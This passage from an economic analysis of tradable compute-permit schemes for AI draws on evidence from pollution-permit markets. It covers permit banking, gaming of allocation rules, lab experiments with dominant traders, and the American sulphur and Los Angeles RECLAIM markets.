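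Yoon attributes the low price to the limit on saving permits, because companies had no reason to hold permits they couldn't use in the scarcer years ahead. Segye Ilbo's *탄소배출권 거래 1년 새 40% 뚝*, a newspaper report from February 2026, attributes it to over-allocation. It cites a government survey in which 58% of responding companies had covered all their 2024 emissions with the permits they had received. Both explanations can be true, because a surplus lowers the price much further when companies can't carry it into a year of shortage.

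Later prices support Yoon, who had warned that they might jump in 2026 when a tighter cap arrived. The government approved the new cap, almost 17% lower, in November 2025. If companies had been free to save permits, they should have bought them at once and driven up the price. Yet by Park's figures a permit cost 10,300 won in early January, slightly less than in October. By 20 August it cost 30,100 won. Other factors may have contributed to the rise, and the ministry would not rule out increased coal-fired generation after war in the Middle East as one of them.

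Korea has since loosened its rule on saving permits. For 2025 permits, a company can keep five for each one it sells. That number will rise from six in 2026 to ten in 2030, when a company will need to sell only an eleventh of its surplus to keep the rest.

China's limit, in force since 2024, also rewards selling. A power company used to be able to carry forward any number of permits, but can now carry forward only 10,000 plus 1.5 times its net sales since 2019. The limit's effect on prices is hard to isolate because China was also bringing steel, cement and aluminium producers into the market and gave them free permits for all their 2024 emissions.

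A rule of this kind would do little about a dominant seller of compute permits. The large firm in the table above sells 20 spare permits and saves 20, so it would comply even with Korea's strictest version. The rule most restricts a cautious firm that wants to sell nothing. China's fixed amount eases this restriction for small companies. A company that emits 26,000 tons a year, the minimum for inclusion in the scheme, can save more than a third of a year's permits without selling any. A compute regulator could give small laboratories a similar exemption.

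Limits on saving may also give large buyers more power over the price. In Liski and Montero's model, small firms can resist a dominant buyer only because they can keep their permits and wait. If the permits are about to expire, they gain nothing by waiting, and the buyer can push the price down much as it does in Hahn's model.

### Would anyone save compute permits?

Saving a compute permit often means leaving chips idle this year and finding more of them next year. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so saving is expensive for a developer whose data centres are ready to run, and developers would probably save less than power companies do. The price would still follow Hotelling's rule while anyone was saving, because a trader with no chips could hold permits. A developer with more permits than chips can save at much lower cost, which also makes it the most likely hoarder. It might have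 spare permits because its data centre is late, or because its free allocation is based on past use and its business has since shrunk.

Better algorithms could weaken or strengthen the motive to save compute permits. Liski and Montero note that technical progress weakens the motive to save pollution permits, since it makes future emissions cuts cheaper. Similarly, if developers will need less compute for the same result, future permits are worth less. But cheaper results may attract so many more users that demand for compute grows anyway. In Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a saved permit would also cover more FLOP as chips became more energy-efficient.

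A fast-growing cap makes hoarding less effective. Under Plan A, production may grow fourfold a year. If permits grew at the same rate and companies could save them, a company that saved a tenth of one year's permits would hold the equivalent of only 2.5% of the next year's.

Nobody can be sure what a compute cap will be in five years, so every developer has a reason to keep some permits as insurance. Liski and Montero suspect that uncertainty also makes market power worse, though they leave it out of their model. Saved permits create a separate problem for a scheme like Christoph's, which caps training for safety reasons. A developer that had saved its permits for five years could use them all at once on a training run five times as large as one year's permits would allow. A regulator might reasonably limit saving for that reason alone.

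If firms can save permits, temporary hoarding could cost them very little, and a race for AI leadership could make it worthwhile. Suppose a firm has ten spare permits, worth $600 in total, that it can't use this year. If they expire, keeping them from its rivals costs the firm $600. If it can save them and the price rises at the rate of interest, it can sell them next year and lose nothing. In a pollution market, the rivals would only have to wait, but in AI they might lose the lead after a year without enough compute.

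## How could firms game the rules that hand out and count permits?

A firm too small to move the permit price can still gain by getting more free permits or by owing fewer for the same work. A large firm can do this too, often at a lower cost per permit. How firms can do this depends on how the regulator calculates allocations and which computing it counts.

### When computing earns permits

Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, a company's free permits equal its FLOP multiplied by a benchmark and an assistance factor. Suppose the benchmark and the assistance factor are both 1, and a company needs only 0.9 permits per unit of FLOP. If it runs 100 units, it receives 100 permits, uses 90 and has 10 to sell. If it doubles its computing to 200 units, it has 20 to sell, and the regulator has to issue 100 more permits.

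The scheme therefore has no fixed total. Bornstein and Bedi contrast cap-and-trade, where nobody can create new permits, with credit programmes, where companies earn credits for beating a standard and total emissions can keep growing. Their formula makes their scheme behave like a credit programme. Because the benchmark limits only the power per FLOP, the total number of FLOP can grow even as the benchmark falls, although Bornstein and Bedi expect both to fall as companies become more efficient. If the benchmark falls by 10% while companies double their computing, the regulator issues 80% more permits. If every company beats the benchmark, the regulator issues more permits than companies need, however much they compute, and the permit price drops to zero.

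To see what the formula does to a company's choices, let *p* be the permit price, *E* the permits the company needs per FLOP, *B* the benchmark and *C* the assistance factor. One more FLOP costs the company *pE* in permits. It also adds *CB* permits to the company's allocation, usually in a later year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar's worth of those later permits. The net permit cost of a FLOP is then

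*p*(*E* − δ*CB*).

If the allocation is based on the current year's FLOP, δ is 1. It is lower if the permits arrive later or the company doubts that the scheme will last. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU averages output over two years. With this average, each FLOP counts half towards each of two allocations, which delays the reward but hardly reduces it.

The paper's second theorem, that every company computes less under the scheme, leaves out this reward because it assumes a fixed allocation. The table repeats the earlier calculation (*k* = 1, *a* = 0.01) with a permit price of 0.01, *B* = *C* = 1 and δ = 0.95. Without the scheme, each company's compute use would be 10.

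| Permits needed per FLOP | Use with a fixed allocation | Use when FLOP earn permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.25 | 10.26 |
| 1.0 | 7.07 | 9.76 |
| 1.2 | 6.74 | 8.94 |

The most efficient company now computes slightly more than it would without a scheme. The company that exactly meets the benchmark cuts its use by 2% instead of 29%.

A company would not run useless calculations to earn permits at these prices, since each FLOP costs 0.01 in electricity and other expenses and earns the most efficient company only 0.0005 net. The permit price would have to be 20 times higher to break even. Producing extra waste could be profitable for some Russian chemical plants, however, because they earned carbon credits for destroying waste gases, and the credits could be worth more than the destruction cost. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*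 reports that the plants generated dramatically more waste gas after crediting began in 2008, citing Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) in *Nature Climate Change*.

Rewarding output with permits can be useful when firms have market power over their products, because such firms produce too little. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a review, describes a simulation of the American cement industry that compared ways of allocating carbon permits. When a ton of carbon dioxide did less than $40 of damage, every method made society worse off, but rules that tied permits to current production or emissions did much better than the others. An AI developer that restricts access to keep its prices high might likewise serve more customers if computing earned it permits, but this would do little to help a regulator trying to limit total compute.

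### Sharing out a fixed total

A regulator could restore the cap by scaling all allocations down to a fixed total, as the EU does with a correction factor. Each firm would then earn permits at its rivals' expense. Böhringer and Lange, in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, warned that allocation rules can affect efficiency if firms anticipate how their current decisions will change their future allocations. However, *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* credits them with showing that a closed market with a fixed number of firms can still be efficient if the regulator keeps updating the base year.

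Every firm gets the same reward for each unit it uses, so the reward raises the permit price without changing how much each firm uses. In the earlier market with a cap of 90 units, price takers paid $60 per permit. Suppose the regulator now gives out half of each year's permits in proportion to the previous year's use and auctions the rest. Each unit of use then earns half a permit the next year. Ignoring interest, firms bid the price up to $120, because they expect that half permit to be worth $60. The large firm still uses 60 units and the small firms 30.

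But a newcomer has to find $120 now and wait a year for the other $60, which is a problem for a laboratory short of cash. And under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, the reward depends on FLOP while the permits cover power, so energy-efficient firms get a larger reward per permit. Those firms would end up with more of the permits, even where others valued the power more.

A large firm gains less from each unit of extra computing in this contest than a small one, because some of the permits it wins come out of its own allocation. A firm with 40% of all use gains only about 60% as much as a very small firm would. But if the large firm also profits from its rivals' shortage, each permit it takes from them is worth more to it than the permit price.

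### Fixing the baseline

A regulator could address Bornstein and Bedi's problem by basing free permits on a past period that companies can no longer change. One more FLOP then earns a company no extra free permits, so the FLOP's permit cost returns to *pE* and their second theorem holds again, as long as companies believe the regulator will never update the baseline.

A regulator would find it hard to promise fixed baselines in a growing industry. A developer whose use quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently has, would use 16 times its baseline after two years, so free permits equal to the whole baseline would cover about 6% of its needs. A newcomer would have no baseline and receive no free permits, while a shrinking company would keep getting permits for work it no longer did. The regulator would soon face pressure to revise the baselines, and companies that expected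 a revision would again have a reason to compute more.

The EU's rules for 2013 to 2020 combined a fixed baseline with some adjustment for falling output. A factory that produced at least half its historical output received its full free allocation. Below half it received 50% of that allocation, below a quarter 25%, and below a tenth nothing. A small change in output near one of these thresholds could therefore greatly change the next year's allocation.

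*EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cement works with a historical output of 1 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. Weak demand would cut its output to 400,000 tonnes and its allocation by half, which would cost it €3.25 million at €9 per permit. It could keep the full allocation by making another 100,000 tonnes. The extra emissions would use up permits worth €0.72 million, leaving a gain of €2.53 million before the cost of making the unneeded clinker.

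Company executives confirmed in interviews that their firms did this. Some firms exported the extra clinker, and some put more of it into their cement, which made the cement dirtier. In the published version of the study, Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds led to 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012, or 5% of EU output. The thresholds reduced free allocation by 4%, while allocation in proportion to output would have reduced it by 32%. These figures depend on an estimate of what the plants would have produced without the rule, but the interviews make the basic finding credible.

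The firms could also shift production from a plant well above the threshold to one just below it, to get more permits without changing their total output. Only a company with several plants can do this. A compute regulator that set allocations separately for each data centre would give large developers the same advantage over a start-up with one site. Allocating permits by company would remove that advantage.

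### Computing more before the baseline year

Firms that know a coming year will serve as the baseline have a reason to use more compute that year. Something similar happened in the American surf clam fishery before it introduced tradable catch rights in 1990. A Cato Institute article reports that the decision to give the rights to active vessels drew boats back into the fishery, which put more pressure on the clams. The final formula based each vessel's rights on its catch history. Once owners could trade the rights separately from the boats, the number of active boats fell.

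The evidence from carbon markets is less clear. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery estimate that firms cut emissions by 107 million tonnes in some countries between 2005 and 2007 but raised them by 119 million tonnes in others. They attribute the increase to over-allocation and possibly to uncertainty about how governments would calculate later allocations. Some firms may have polluted more to protect their future permits, but country totals are not enough to establish this.

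The cost of raising a compute baseline would depend on whether a company had idle machines. Suppose each extra unit of compute in the baseline year brings half a permit a year for five years, and permits cost $60. Ignoring interest, each extra unit earns $150 in permits. A large developer with idle chips might pay only $20 for the electricity, while a start-up that had to rent machines might pay $160, so only the large developer would compute more. If every company raised its baseline by the same proportion under a fixed cap, they would all get the same permits as before and would have wasted the electricity.

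A regulator can prevent most of this by choosing a year that ended before anyone expected the scheme. A company might still start early if it thought a scheme was likely enough. In this example, a 10% chance of the $150 reward is worth $15, which is less than even the large developer's $20 cost, but a 20% chance is worth $30, which more than covers it.

### Lobbying over the assistance factor

Bornstein and Bedi would let the regulator raise a company's assistance factor to discourage it from moving abroad or to reward clean energy, and lower it for dirty energy, earlier violations or monopolistic behaviour. Companies could argue over each of these grounds. At a permit price of $60 and a benchmark of 1, raising the factor from 1 to 1.1 is worth $6,000 a year to a company that runs 1,000 units of FLOP and $60 to one that runs ten. The larger company gains a hundred times as much, but preparing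 a case and paying lobbyists does not cost it a hundred times as much.

The effect of lobbying on the permit market depends on who lobbies. *Permit markets with political and market distortions* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2020) models two dominant firms that lobby for shares of a fixed block of pollution permits. Each firm's share of the block equals its share of the total lobbying effort. The two firms then trade with each other and with a fringe of small firms, and their trades affect the price.

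Of two large firms, the one that finds it more expensive to cut pollution lobbies harder and gets more permits. If that firm is a buyer, lobbying makes the market more efficient, whether the other firm buys or sells. The extra permits bring it closer to the number it will use, so it buys fewer and distorts the price less. If both firms are sellers, lobbying increases their combined sales and makes the market less efficient. This fits Hahn's finding that a dominant firm does least harm when its allocation matches its needs.

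Dickson and MacKenzie leave out the cost of lobbying, which makes the result for buyers less reassuring. In the standard contest that their model builds on, two equal firms competing for permits worth $1,000 spend $250 each and end up with half the permits each, as they would have without lobbying. Five equal firms would spend $800 in total. The model also gives small firms a set number of permits that lobbying doesn't affect, but under a fixed compute cap, a higher factor for one company could mean fewer permits for everyone else.

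British data from the start of the EU's carbon market allow a rare comparison between the permits officials first proposed for each firm and those it received after a chance to appeal. The economist Ashwin Rode found that, for a given first proposal, firms with financial connections to more members of the House of Commons received significantly more permits. Connected firms may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the connections won them permits. Rode estimates the loss from lobbying at more than €100 million, but he inferred this from a contest model because there are no data on what the firms spent.

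### Pressure on safety scores

In Christoph's scheme, a developer with a lower risk multiplier needs fewer permits. It can lower its multiplier by making its model safer or by persuading the independent evaluators that the model is already safer than they thought.

Christoph compares these multipliers to the rules on bank capital, which require banks to fund more of a loan with shareholders' money if the loan is riskier. Germany let banks calculate these risks with their own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans and found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

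Supervisors certified these models one loan portfolio at a time and withheld approval until they thought a model was reliable, according to the Cato Institute's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a summary of the same research. Reported risks still fell for the portfolios that moved to the new system.

The German evidence probably overstates the problem, because the banks scored themselves and Christoph's evaluators would be outsiders. But evaluators would still depend on developers for information, and perhaps for fees if developers could choose who assessed them. An evaluator that worked mainly for five frontier developers could not easily afford to lose one as a client. If every multiplier came out 10% too low, the cap would allow 11% more risk-weighted computing than the regulator intended.

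Large banks gained from the German rules at the expense of smaller ones, and something similar could happen with compute even if nobody manipulated the scores. A developer can build a safeguard once and use it to lower the multiplier on all its training runs. A small developer would therefore have to spend more per FLOP than a large one to earn the same multiplier, unless the evaluators gave it cheap access to shared tests and safeguards. A developer that could not afford the safeguard would need more permits for the same amount of training.

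### Thresholds and labels

A compute threshold spares small developers the cost of the scheme, but it gives developers just above it a reason to get below it. Suppose a training run of 100 units or more needs permits for all its compute, at $10 a unit. Permits for a run of 100 units would cost $1,000, while a run of 99 would need none. The regulator could remove this jump by requiring permits only for the compute above 100 units. But a developer would still save $1,000 by doing two runs of 100 units instead of one run of 200.

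Two half-sized runs usually can't produce the same model as one large run, which limits what a developer can gain by splitting its work. Models built in several stages are harder cases. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the stage that gives a model its general knowledge. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and for generating synthetic training data.

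Under the narrower definition, a developer could keep the first stage below the threshold and improve the model afterwards. The same article reports that many later improvements help a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times, although they require far less compute. Counting the compute used in every stage deals with much of this problem. A developer might also divide work among affiliated companies, but a regulator could add their compute together. These arrangements favour large organisations with several teams and subsidiaries, and a university laboratory far below the threshold has no reason to split its work.

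A cap on only one kind of computing creates a similar incentive. Developers can sometimes get equally good results with less training if the model does more computing each time it answers, which would save permits under Christoph's cap on training. Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, a developer might instead train the model more so that each answer needs less computing. In both cases the developer really changes the work it does, and the regulator may even welcome this.

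Relabelling moves work into a different category without changing the work itself. A model generating synthetic data runs much as it does when answering customers, but its output is used to train another model. The EU's definition counts this as training, while Bornstein and Bedi's cap covers only inference for consumer use. Their formula also affects which label a company prefers. If *E* is greater than δ*CB*, the company loses permits overall by running inference, so it would rather call borderline work development. If *E* is smaller, it gains permits and would rather call the same work customer service.

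A company that both trains models and serves millions of users has plenty of work that could be classed as either training or inference, and lawyers to argue for the classification it prefers. A start-up that only builds products on another company's model has almost no such work. Capping both training and inference would remove most of the incentive to game the classification, but it would also limit the research that Bornstein and Bedi want to protect.

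### Moving abroad

Free permits are meant to keep companies from moving abroad, but they work only if a company loses them when it leaves. Suppose a company needs 100 permits a year at $60 each and receives 80 of them free. Moving its computing abroad would make it $6,000 a year better off if it could keep and sell the free permits, but only $1,200 better off if it lost them.

A regulator could cancel the permits of any company that left. It would then have to decide how much computing a company must keep at home to count as staying, and could end up with thresholds like those that distorted cement production. Bornstein and Bedi's formula avoids the need for a threshold by reducing a company's permits in step with its output. For a company close to the benchmark, the net permit cost of a FLOP is almost zero, so it would save little by moving. This is the best argument for their formula, but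 the low net cost also causes the formula's main weakness, which is that such a company saves little by computing less.

Small companies can be more mobile than large ones. A start-up that rents its machines may be able to switch to a data centre in another country within weeks, while a company that has spent billions on buildings and power connections can't move them. But a large developer with sites in several countries can shift some of its work between them and choose where to build next.

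A frontier developer also has more influence than a start-up when it threatens to relocate. The government would lose more jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity if the developer left, and it can't easily tell whether the threat is a bluff. Bornstein and Bedi would allow a higher assistance factor for companies that might relocate, so a large developer could gain permits by making a threat it never intended to carry out.

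## What have laboratory experiments with large traders shown?

In most laboratory experiments, a large trader can move the permit price in its own favour. When firms compete only for permits, this mostly shifts money from small firms to the large one. Experiments where the firms also sell the same product have found much greater harm, although one with different trading rules did not. All of these experiments modelled pollution permits rather than compute permits.

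In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter gives each participant a firm with set costs and pays them a share of its profits in cash. Because the experimenter knows every firm's costs, they can work out the efficient outcome and measure how far the traders fall short of it. This is hard to do in a real market, where outsiders rarely know what a permit is worth to each firm.

### One dominant firm and ten small ones

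*Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* (Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, 1995) tested both kinds of market power, over permits alone and over both permits and a product. Godby gives the full results in his thesis. Each of the 12 sessions had 11 participants, mostly undergraduates. One ran a dominant firm that could make ten units of the product, and the other ten ran small firms that could make one unit each. For every unit, a firm had to either use a permit or pay to clean up the pollution. Each session had ten trading periods with ten permits in each, and firms could not save permits for later periods.

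The participants traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously and a trade happens whenever somebody accepts one. Permits can therefore sell at different prices, whereas Hahn's model has a single price. After the permit market closed, each firm decided how much to produce.

The experimenters gave all the permits either to the dominant firm, which made it a seller, or to the small firms, which made it a buyer. They also either fixed the product price or let it fall as total output rose. The dominant firm could gain by holding back its rivals only when the product price varied with output. The efficient permit price was 105 laboratory dollars throughout.

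| Dominant firm's role | Product price | Permit price predicted with market power | Average permit price | Share of possible gain from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Fixed | 90 | 87 | 71% |
| Seller | Fixed | 110 | 125 | 96% |
| Buyer | Varies with output | 75 | 64 | −42% |
| Seller | Varies with output | 180 | 207 | −140% |

(The last column covers the final five periods, when participants had some practice.)

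The dominant firm moved the price in the predicted direction in all four cases, on average by more than theory predicted. When the product price was fixed, permits still mostly reached the firms that needed them. But when a dominant seller could also influence the product price, trade left total value lower than if nobody had traded. In 22 of 30 periods, the dominant firm left at least one permit unused.

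The percentages make the damage look bigger than it was. In the two cases with a variable product price, the starting allocation achieved about 94% of the maximum value, so trade could add only about 6%. A loss of 140% of that possible gain is roughly 8% of the maximum.

Exclusion hurt the dominant seller's rivals and customers, and it was not very profitable for the seller either. The seller earned 97% of all profits, but in two of the three sessions it made slightly less than it would have without permit trading.

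The loss with a dominant buyer had a different cause. Buying enough permits to exclude rivals was too expensive, and the dominant firm didn't try. Theory predicted a small gain from trade, but the small firms that should have sold their permits often kept them, perhaps because they had to decide before they knew the product price. Small AI developers unsure of next year's demand might do the same.

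### Fewer rivals, resale and a fairer start

Godby then replaced the ten small firms with five that could make two units each, and let everyone resell permits. Final permit prices did not differ statistically from those in the first experiment. When the product price could vary, trade again destroyed value, with losses equal to 42% of the possible gain with a dominant buyer and 119% with a dominant seller.

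Resale led to a lot of speculation. In every version of the experiment, at least 30% of trades on average moved permits in the wrong direction or between firms on the same side of the market. Sessions in which buyers paid more than the permits were worth to them tended to be less efficient. Resale did not clearly restrain the dominant firm, even though it allowed other traders to buy permits and compete with it.

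In a third experiment, Godby gave out permits in proportion to each firm's capacity, with five for the large firm and one for each of the five small ones. This was close to the efficient allocation, in which the large firm would hold six or seven. As Hahn's model implies, the large firm then had little or no power over the permit price.

There was also little left to gain from trade. With a fixed product price, trade could add only 2% to total value, and participants achieved about a third of that. With a variable product price, it could add 6%, but participants lost value equal to a third of the possible gain. On average, the large firm finished with about as many permits as it started with.

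This is the Godby experiment most like a compute scheme that gives out free permits based on past use. Trading was sluggish, which is consistent with Dickson and MacKenzie's warning that newcomers to such a scheme may find nobody willing to sell.

### Experiments with milder results

Brown-Kruse and colleagues' results were surprising because earlier experiments had suggested that double auctions restrain monopolists. In 1981 the economist Vernon Smith tested markets with one seller and five buyers. In one of his three sessions the price fell to the competitive level, and in another it ended only slightly above that level. Buyers waited for better offers, and the seller often gave in. Waiting also prevented some worthwhile trades.

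Muller, Mestelman and colleagues (2002), in *Can Double Auctions Control Monopoly and Monopsony Power in Emissions Trading Markets?*, had the same people trade both with and without a dominant firm. This separates the effect of market power from differences between groups of participants. Across 24 markets, they found clear evidence that dominant traders used their power. According to the 1999 version, *Can auctions control market power in emissions trading markets*, these traders most often did so by price discrimination, charging different prices to different buyers or paying different prices to different sellers.

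Price discrimination can be efficient and still be very bad for small firms. In the earlier example, a single holder of 60 spare permits sold 30 for $60 each and left the rest unused. If it could sell each permit for the most that any buyer would pay, it would sell all 60 for a total of $3,600. Every permit would be used, but the small firms would pay as much for their extra compute as it was worth to them.

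No seller could discriminate that well in practice. But in *Market Power in Tradable Emission Markets*, Cason, Gangadharan and Duke (2002) review this work and conclude that discrimination kept Muller and colleagues' markets fairly efficient, and that the main harm was to the distribution of income.

Cason and colleagues' experiment modelled a proposed market for nitrogen permits in Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, where one sewage company produced about 94% of the nitrogen from the sources the market would cover. In 24 sessions, four buyers faced either one seller or two. The competitive price was between 391 and 512, and a monopolist's most profitable single price was 905. Prices started high but fell over the ten periods towards an estimated level of about 516.

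Prices were near the competitive level, so, as in Montero's example, they alone would not have revealed the market's inefficiency. With one seller, a perfect monopolist would have achieved 83% of the possible gains from trade, and the measured efficiency was not statistically different from that in any period.

Adding a second seller, which would have made 16% of sales under competition, had no statistically significant effect on price or efficiency. This is weak evidence that a second seller doesn't help, because results varied so much between sessions. When one firm dominates, results depend a lot on who runs it. In the third period, for example, sellers in about a quarter of sessions earned close to 90% or more of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

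### A different result for exclusion

Carlén (2002), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, returned to the most damaging case, in which a dominant seller of permits also competes in the product market. He used the same costs as Godby. Godby's firms had to settle their permit holdings before they produced anything, but Carlén let firms trade permits while they were producing and selling electricity, and for three minutes afterwards. He also let them pay a penalty of 250 for each missing permit.

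In the last two of five periods, the closing permit price averaged 100, slightly below the competitive price of 105 to 110 and well below the 180 that the theory of exclusion predicted. The dominant firm held about six permits instead of the predicted nine. Efficiency averaged 96%, compared with 93 to 94% if nobody had traded permits. The dominant firm still held back some electricity.

This result is encouraging but not very secure. Carlén ran only three sessions, and efficiency over all five periods was 92%, no better than without trade. The dominant firms might also have found a better strategy with more practice.

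Average prices in the experiment also showed no sign of a squeeze before the surrender date, although the dominant firm started with every permit and was well placed to attempt one. Over the five periods, the closing permit price averaged 116, below the average of 145 for all trades.

### Why the results differ

The link to a product market seems to matter most. When Brown-Kruse and colleagues changed it but kept the costs and the starting allocation the same, trade with a dominant seller went from achieving 96% of the possible gain to causing a loss equal to 140% of that gain. This comparison is particularly relevant to a narrow cap on frontier training.

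Carlén's result suggests that a dominant firm may find it harder to keep rivals out if firms can compute first and obtain permits later. A compute scheme in which developers surrender permits at the end of the year would resemble Carlén's market. Plan A would be closer to Godby's, because a company would need a permit before it could build a chip. However, Carlén also gave participants more information about one another's costs, paid them more and told them that they were trading carbon permits, so his experiment can't show which change made the difference.

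Information is a less convincing explanation. Brown-Kruse and colleagues told the dominant firm its rivals' costs, which might have helped it hold out for a better price, but Godby observed that participants in that role rarely seemed to use the information. Cason and colleagues told the large seller the range of other traders' costs and values in only some sessions, and found no significant effect on prices.

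The number of small firms may matter less than whether there are enough permits for all of them. In Smith's markets, every buyer could get something even if the seller charged the monopoly price, so waiting for a lower price was fairly safe. In Brown-Kruse and colleagues' markets, a small firm that waited might get no permit. Godby's switch from ten small firms to five did not remove that risk, which may be why the switch had so little effect. Under a tight compute cap, start-ups would face the same risk and might soon accept a large seller's price.

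Large buyers have generally been more successful than large sellers at moving prices in their favour. Cason and colleagues calculated that, in the last period of Brown-Kruse and colleagues' sessions, dominant sellers achieved 40% of the price rise that theory predicted, while dominant buyers achieved 166% of the predicted fall. Muller and colleagues also found that buyers used market power most effectively. This makes the low prices in the earlier example of a dominant buyer more plausible. But the small sellers in Brown-Kruse and colleagues' experiment could not save permits, and Liski and Montero's theory predicts that a large buyer loses most of its power when small sellers can save them.

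### Large firms on both sides

Most of these experiments had one dominant firm, whereas a compute market would probably have several. Schnier and colleagues tested the model in which every trader is large and firms shift their supply or demand schedules. Their participants held back less than theory predicts. The model also predicts that markets with more traders waste less of the gains from trade, but in the experiment efficiency did not depend on market size. In some cases, buyers or sellers took more of the gains than the model predicted. A regulator should therefore be careful about relying on the model's estimate that five equal firms would waste only 4% of the gains.

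### From students to AI companies

Participants in Brown-Kruse and colleagues' experiment earned about 25 Canadian dollars for two hours. Some bought permits at prices that guaranteed a loss, a mistake a company would be less likely to repeat. An AI developer's specialists could spend months studying its rivals' needs, probably with the help of its own models. The developer might use market power more skilfully than a student, but its rivals would also be better prepared.

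The small firms' losses are especially weak evidence about access. In Carlén's experiment, the small producers lost money as a group in ten of the 15 periods. Carlén points out that several of them had no profitable trades to make across a wide range of prices, and that people with nothing useful to do in an experiment may trade anyway. A start-up in that position could stay out of the market.

Other differences make the experiments look too reassuring. A session lasts a couple of hours, which gives traders little time to build the tacit collusion that two AI companies could develop over several years. The students taking part also had no chance to win a lasting lead in an industry by leaving a rival short of permits. The double auction may also be unusually good at restraining large firms. Cason and colleagues recommend testing markets in which traders bargain in pairs, which is how a few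 frontier developers might well trade.

The size of the losses also cannot be carried over to compute, because it depends on the costs that the experimenters chose. Cason and colleagues addressed this by using the estimated costs of the companies that would have traded in Port Phillip Bay, while the state government was still studying whether to create the market. A compute regulator could do the same with estimates of what extra compute is worth to each developer, and could recruit professional traders to play the largest firms.

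## How have large firms behaved in real permit markets?

Large firms in pollution markets have sometimes paid prices or held permits that their ordinary needs do not easily explain, but the main studies do not prove that any firm manipulated the permit price. Researchers studying real markets do not know each firm's costs, as an experimenter would, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as a firm that pays more than other buyers or keeps permits it can never use.

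### The American sulphur market

From 1995, the Acid Rain Program required American power companies to surrender a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. The government was generous with permits until 1999. In 2000 it cut the companies' allocations and brought many more plants into the scheme. Four companies received 42.5% of the permits for the first five years: Southern Company (13.5%), American Electric Power (13.2%), FirstEnergy (9.3%) and Allegheny Power (6.5%).

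Companies that large might have kept the price up by releasing their saved permits slowly. According to Liski and Montero, this is profitable only if a firm has more permits than it would need over the whole period in which the industry uses up its saved permits. They therefore compared the four companies' permits with their emissions up to 2003, and projected both to 2012, when they expected the industry's saved permits to run out.

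| Period | Four companies' permits minus emissions | All companies' permits minus emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | +5.3 million | +11.6 million |
| 1995–2003 | +1.1 million | +6.5 million |
| 1995–2012 (projected) | −6.1 million | +0.6 million |

Over the whole period, the four companies would have to buy about six million permits from smaller companies. They looked like potential hoarders in 1999, when they held 45% of the industry's surplus, but from 2000 they emitted about 3.2 million tons a year and received only 2.1 million permits. As buyers overall, they do not fit the description of a dominant seller, which sells too few permits but still sells some. Adding the next two largest holders, which would raise the group's share of the surplus to 56%, did not change the result.

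Theory and trading records both suggest that the four did not use their size to keep the price low. In Liski and Montero's theory, large buyers have little power to do so when other firms can save permits. Montero points out that a buyer trying to hold down the price would have no reason to sell, yet by the end of 2000 American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million permits and Southern about 1.5 million. He also cites his earlier work with Denny Ellerman, which found that the industry's total emissions from 1995 to 2003 were reasonably close to a simulation of a competitive market. If a large seller had been hoarding, the industry would have used up its saved permits more slowly.

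This is fairly good evidence that the largest companies did not hoard, but Liski and Montero say it is not a formal test of market power. Such a test would compare permit prices with each company's cost of cutting emissions, and they had no reliable cost estimates. Their projection also assumes that the four companies' share of emissions would stay the same after 2003. The theory assumes that a company buying permits wants them to be cheap, but some power producers in California may have wanted to pay more.

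### Southern California's power producers

RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxide permits in the Los Angeles area, opened in 1994 with 390 participants. Each permit covered one pound of emissions in a particular year. The regulator reduced the number of permits every year, but until 1999 it still issued more than firms needed. Permits for 2000 emissions sold for an average of $2.25 in 1999 and $21.11 in 2000.

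California's wholesale electricity prices also soared in 2000. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, investigated whether some producers had deliberately overpaid for permits. The most expensive plant in use set the price that all producers received, usually across the whole state. A producer could cite the cost of permits to justify a high bid from a dirty plant near Los Angeles, then collect the higher price on everything it sold.

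Suppose a producer's dirtiest plant makes 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in an hour and emits five pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh. Paying $5 more per one-pound permit costs the producer $2,500, but it can now justify bidding $25 more per MWh. If that bid sets the market price, the plant earns back the $2,500, and the producer's cleaner plants outside the area, which make another 1,000 MWh, earn an extra $25,000. These figures are invented, but some plants in the area did emit more than five pounds per MWh. The strategy fails if other producers can undercut the bid. In 2000 they often could not, because California's electricity imports had fallen by about half.

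Kolstad and Wolak first compared the prices that different buyers paid in 1,792 permit purchases. Producers with plants both inside and outside the Los Angeles area paid 21% to 27% more than other buyers for permits for the year 2000, and 25% to 30% more for 2001, but no more than others for earlier years. The average purchase in the market also shrank from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001. Smaller purchases would make sense if some buyers wanted a high price on record and had little use for the permits themselves.

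The second test compared the hourly output of 92 generating units with a simulation of a competitive electricity market. If permits were a real cost, units that needed them should have run less as permit prices rose. Instead, units in the Los Angeles area ran more, relative to the simulation, than in 1998. For producers with plants both inside and outside the area, the increase relative to other owners' units was 67 MWh an hour inside and 47 MWh outside, where units needed no RECLAIM permits. Something other than permits therefore probably explains much of the change.

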